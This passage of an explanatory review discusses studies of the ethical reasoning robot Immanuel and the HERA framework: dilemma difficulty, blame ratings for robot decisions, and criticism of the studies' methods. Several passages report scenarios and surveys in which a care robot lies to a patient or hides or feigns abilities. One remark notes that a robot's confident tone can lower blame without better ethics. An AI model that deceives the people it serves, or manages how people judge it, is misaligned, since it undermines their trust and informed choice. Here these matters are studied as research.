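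Participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgments were more certain of their view at the start than those who leaned towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. Either the robot's disagreement or the effort of defending an opinion may have caused this. The study can't separate the two because Immanuel disagreed with everybody.

Some participants of each kind argued for the lie and others against it, so a person's general leaning was a poor guide to their verdict on this case. Because the arguments varied so much, *Discussions about lying with an ethical reasoning robot* calls for more fine-grained representations of moral reasons.

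In a later study led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, 58% of respondents thought a robot could be justified in lying about something other than itself, according to Cyprus Mail's *if robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024). On average, respondents disapproved when a robot hid an ability or pretended to have one. HERA's model of the lie would treat all three kinds of deception alike, because it records only that Mr Smith acquires a false belief.

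### Causal structure and difficulty

Kuhnert and colleagues had predicted from HERA's causal models that people would find the switch and the pregnancy dilemma equally hard and the boat easier, and their participants' choices fitted this. After each choice, participants also used a slider to rate how much harder their chosen dilemma was, from 0 ("hardly more difficult") to 100 ("extremely more difficult"). Kuhnert and colleagues compared the ratings within each pair and found no significant differences. A comparison between the pairs is more revealing:

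| Pair | Choices | Mean ratings | Mean over all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | 30 and 30 | 72 and 60 | 66 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 | 58 and 51 | 56 |
| Switch and boat | 44 and 16 | 50 and 44 | 48 |

The first pair has the highest ratings, although it should have the lowest if dilemmas with the same causal structure are equally hard. If people used the slider as labelled, half of them found the pregnancy dilemma much harder than the switch, and the other half found it much easier. The even split would then reflect strong disagreement, probably about the content of the stories, rather than equal difficulty. Kuhnert and colleagues didn't test this comparison, and the ratings vary a lot, so it is only a reason for doubt.

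The instructions may also have affected participants' choices, because they told them to try to save lives. That favours the utilitarian option in every dilemma and weakens the conflict between principles that was meant to make some dilemmas hard.

The boat was the only dilemma of its type in the experiment, although Kuhnert and colleagues had modelled another, in which the military can shoot down a hijacked airplane before it crashes into a populated area.

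*The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, a thesis from Göttingen, reports that moral judgments can also depend on whether an action leads to a harm directly or through a chain of intermediate causes. HERA's but-for test does not distinguish between the two cases.

### Blame for four decisions

Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, asked how much people blame robots for particular decisions. Thirty students sat opposite Immanuel, which told each of them four stories about robot "colleagues":

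- **Lying:** a care robot can lie to Mr Smith to make him exercise.
- **Childcare:** a robot babysitter can let a ten-year-old watch a film that the parent has forbidden.
- **Shopping:** a robot receives 10 euros too much in change. It can return the money or donate it to an orphanage, in which case the cashier has to pay for the mistake.
- **Coal:** a robot in a mine can divert a runaway train, which saves four miners and kills one.

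After each story, the student said what the robot should do. Immanuel then revealed what it had done, and the student rated its blame on an 11-point scale. Each student heard about two robots that took option A in the table below and two that took option B. The medians, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Dilemma | Option A | Blame for A | Option B | Blame for B | Students preferring A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
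| Lying | lie | 35 | do not lie | 10 | 16 / 14 |
| Childcare | allow the film | 80 | obey the parent | 0 | 2 / 28 |
| Shopping | donate the money | 70 | return it | 0 | 3 / 27 |
| Coal | save the four | 30 | do not divert the train | 50 | 24 / 6 |

Only the differences for childcare and shopping were statistically significant after a correction for testing several dilemmas at once.

Wächter and Lindner then worked out which option a robot would choose under each of three theories, and added up the medians. A utilitarian robot would choose option A every time, for a total of 215 (35 + 80 + 70 + 30). A deontological robot with rules such as "do not lie" and "do not cause harm" would choose option B every time and total 60. A robot that ranked values such as conformity and benevolence would total between 40 and 65, depending on how it resolved ties. They conclude that rules or values may suit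 companion robots better than utilitarian calculation, but warn that the dilemmas were simple and differed in several ways.

The experiment did not use Immanuel's moral reasoning. An experimenter sat out of sight behind the student and started recorded sentences and movements, a method called "Wizard of Oz". Wächter and Lindner wanted the students to believe that the robot was holding the conversation by itself. The study therefore tested reactions to verdicts, and its results did not depend on how well HERA worked.

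### From blame to a principle

The utilitarian robot's total of 215 depends heavily on what Wächter and Lindner took utilitarianism to require. The childcare and shopping dilemmas account for 150 of it. Wächter and Lindner assume that a utilitarian babysitter would allow the film because it produces more happiness, but a utilitarian could also count the child's nightmares and the parent's loss of trust in the robot. In the shopping dilemma, they say that a utilitarian might be indifferent, since the amount of money is the same wherever it goes. If the utilitarian robot obeyed the parent and returned the money, its total would fall to 65, close to the deontological robot's 60.

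A simpler explanation for the value-based robot's low score is that Wächter and Lindner derived its ranking of values from the same blame ratings they then used to score it. Where the ratings gave no clear order, they let the robot choose either the less blamed option, for a total of 40, or the more popular one, for 65. A program with no ethical principle, only a list of the less blamed option in each story, would also score 40, the lowest possible total.

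People in such a study rate decisions, and different principles can lead to the same decision. A robot might return the cashier's money because keeping it is stealing, because the cashier would suffer, or because its owner could get into trouble. The blame rating would be the same, but robots following these three principles would behave differently in other situations. To find out which principle people prefer, researchers would need cases where the principles lead to different decisions, and ideally a robot that gives its reasons.

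Blaming an agent is also different from judging its action wrong. In the coal dilemma, 24 of the 30 students wanted the robot to save the four miners, but robots that did so still received a median blame of 30. For this dilemma and the lie, blame didn't depend on whether the robot had done what the student wanted. People may think an agent made the right choice and still blame it for a death. An ethical reasoner has to output which action is permissible, and blame ratings don't measure permissibility directly.

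How confidently a robot speaks can change how much people blame it for the same decision. Stellmach and Lindner, in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed 80 people a video in which Immanuel said that it would push the man off the footbridge. In one version it spoke confidently, and in the other it hesitated, said "hm" and looked around. Among all participants, the difference in blame just missed significance (p = 0.052). Among the 53 who had never heard of the trolley problem, median blame on a five-point scale was 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one. The share who thought the push wrong hardly differed, at 77% and 73%.

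The result for the subgroup of 53 is weaker than it looks, because Stellmach and Lindner turned to this subgroup after the main test had failed. But it held up in a follow-up (Stellmach and Lindner, 2019), whose second experiment suggests that people blamed the uncertain robot more because it seemed more human. If so, a designer could reduce blame by making a robot sound more confident, without improving its ethics.

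It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a robot. In *Social Robotics*, their slides for a course at Freiburg, Lindner, Wächter and Nebel (2019) discuss the view that machines are only tools and that people are always responsible for what machines do. On this view, blaming the robot lets its makers off too easily. A student who held this view might give every robot a blame rating of 0, however badly it behaved. Wächter and Lindner found no significant correlation between blame and how intelligent the robots seemed, but people can think a machine intelligent without holding it responsible.

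The students' reasons are probably more useful to an encoder than their ratings. In the childcare dilemma, nobody mentioned making the child as happy as possible, the only consideration behind the supposedly utilitarian verdict. Nine mentioned following instructions, and others mentioned the film's age rating or protecting the child. For the lie, five advised the robot to look for another way to motivate Mr Smith, an option HERA's model doesn't contain. An encoder who added these facts and options would improve the scenario under any of the three theories.
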